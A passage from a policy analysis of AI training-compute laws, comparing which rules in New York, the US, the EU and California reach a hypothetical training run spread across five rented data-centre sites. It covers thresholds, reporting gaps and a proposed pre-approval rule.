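| New York's 50-megawatt pause (permission) | Site | Site | Site | No site | No site |
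| Federal 20-megawatt act (conduct) | Site | Site | Site | All five sites | No site |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP (reporting and conduct) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| SB 53, 10^26 FLOP and revenue (reporting and conduct) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| SB 1047, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million (conduct) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
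| Cloud-customer rule (reporting) | Nobody | Owner, if a lessor counts as a provider | Provider | Each provider | Nobody |

Whether these laws reach the five rentals depends on each law's threshold. Each site draws about 28 megawatts, which is enough to trigger the federal act but not New York's pause. If Hochul signs A11560, its 20-megawatt category would include all five. The providers' reports would also reveal the run, because each site's 20,000 chips could supply about 2.5×10^26 FLOP at peak speed in 145 days. A developer would have to divide the work among thirteen equal contracts to keep each one below 10^26 FLOP.

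In Norway, only the rules attached to the developer or its model still apply, and these have the weakest control over whether training starts. The developer would notify the EU and, when it released the model, publish information under California's law, but neither law requires it to wait for a decision.

A legislature could combine the wider coverage with a duty to get permission by prohibiting any run above 10^26 FLOP without approval. It would then need a rule for a developer that planned to use 9×10^25 FLOP but decided to continue past the threshold. The simplest rule would require approval before the run passes the threshold and make the developer pause if the decision has not arrived. On 100,000 H100s, 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days, so a regulator relying on quarterly reports of past use could learn about the run after it had finished. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal,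 developers would have reported their plans six months ahead, which would have avoided that delay.
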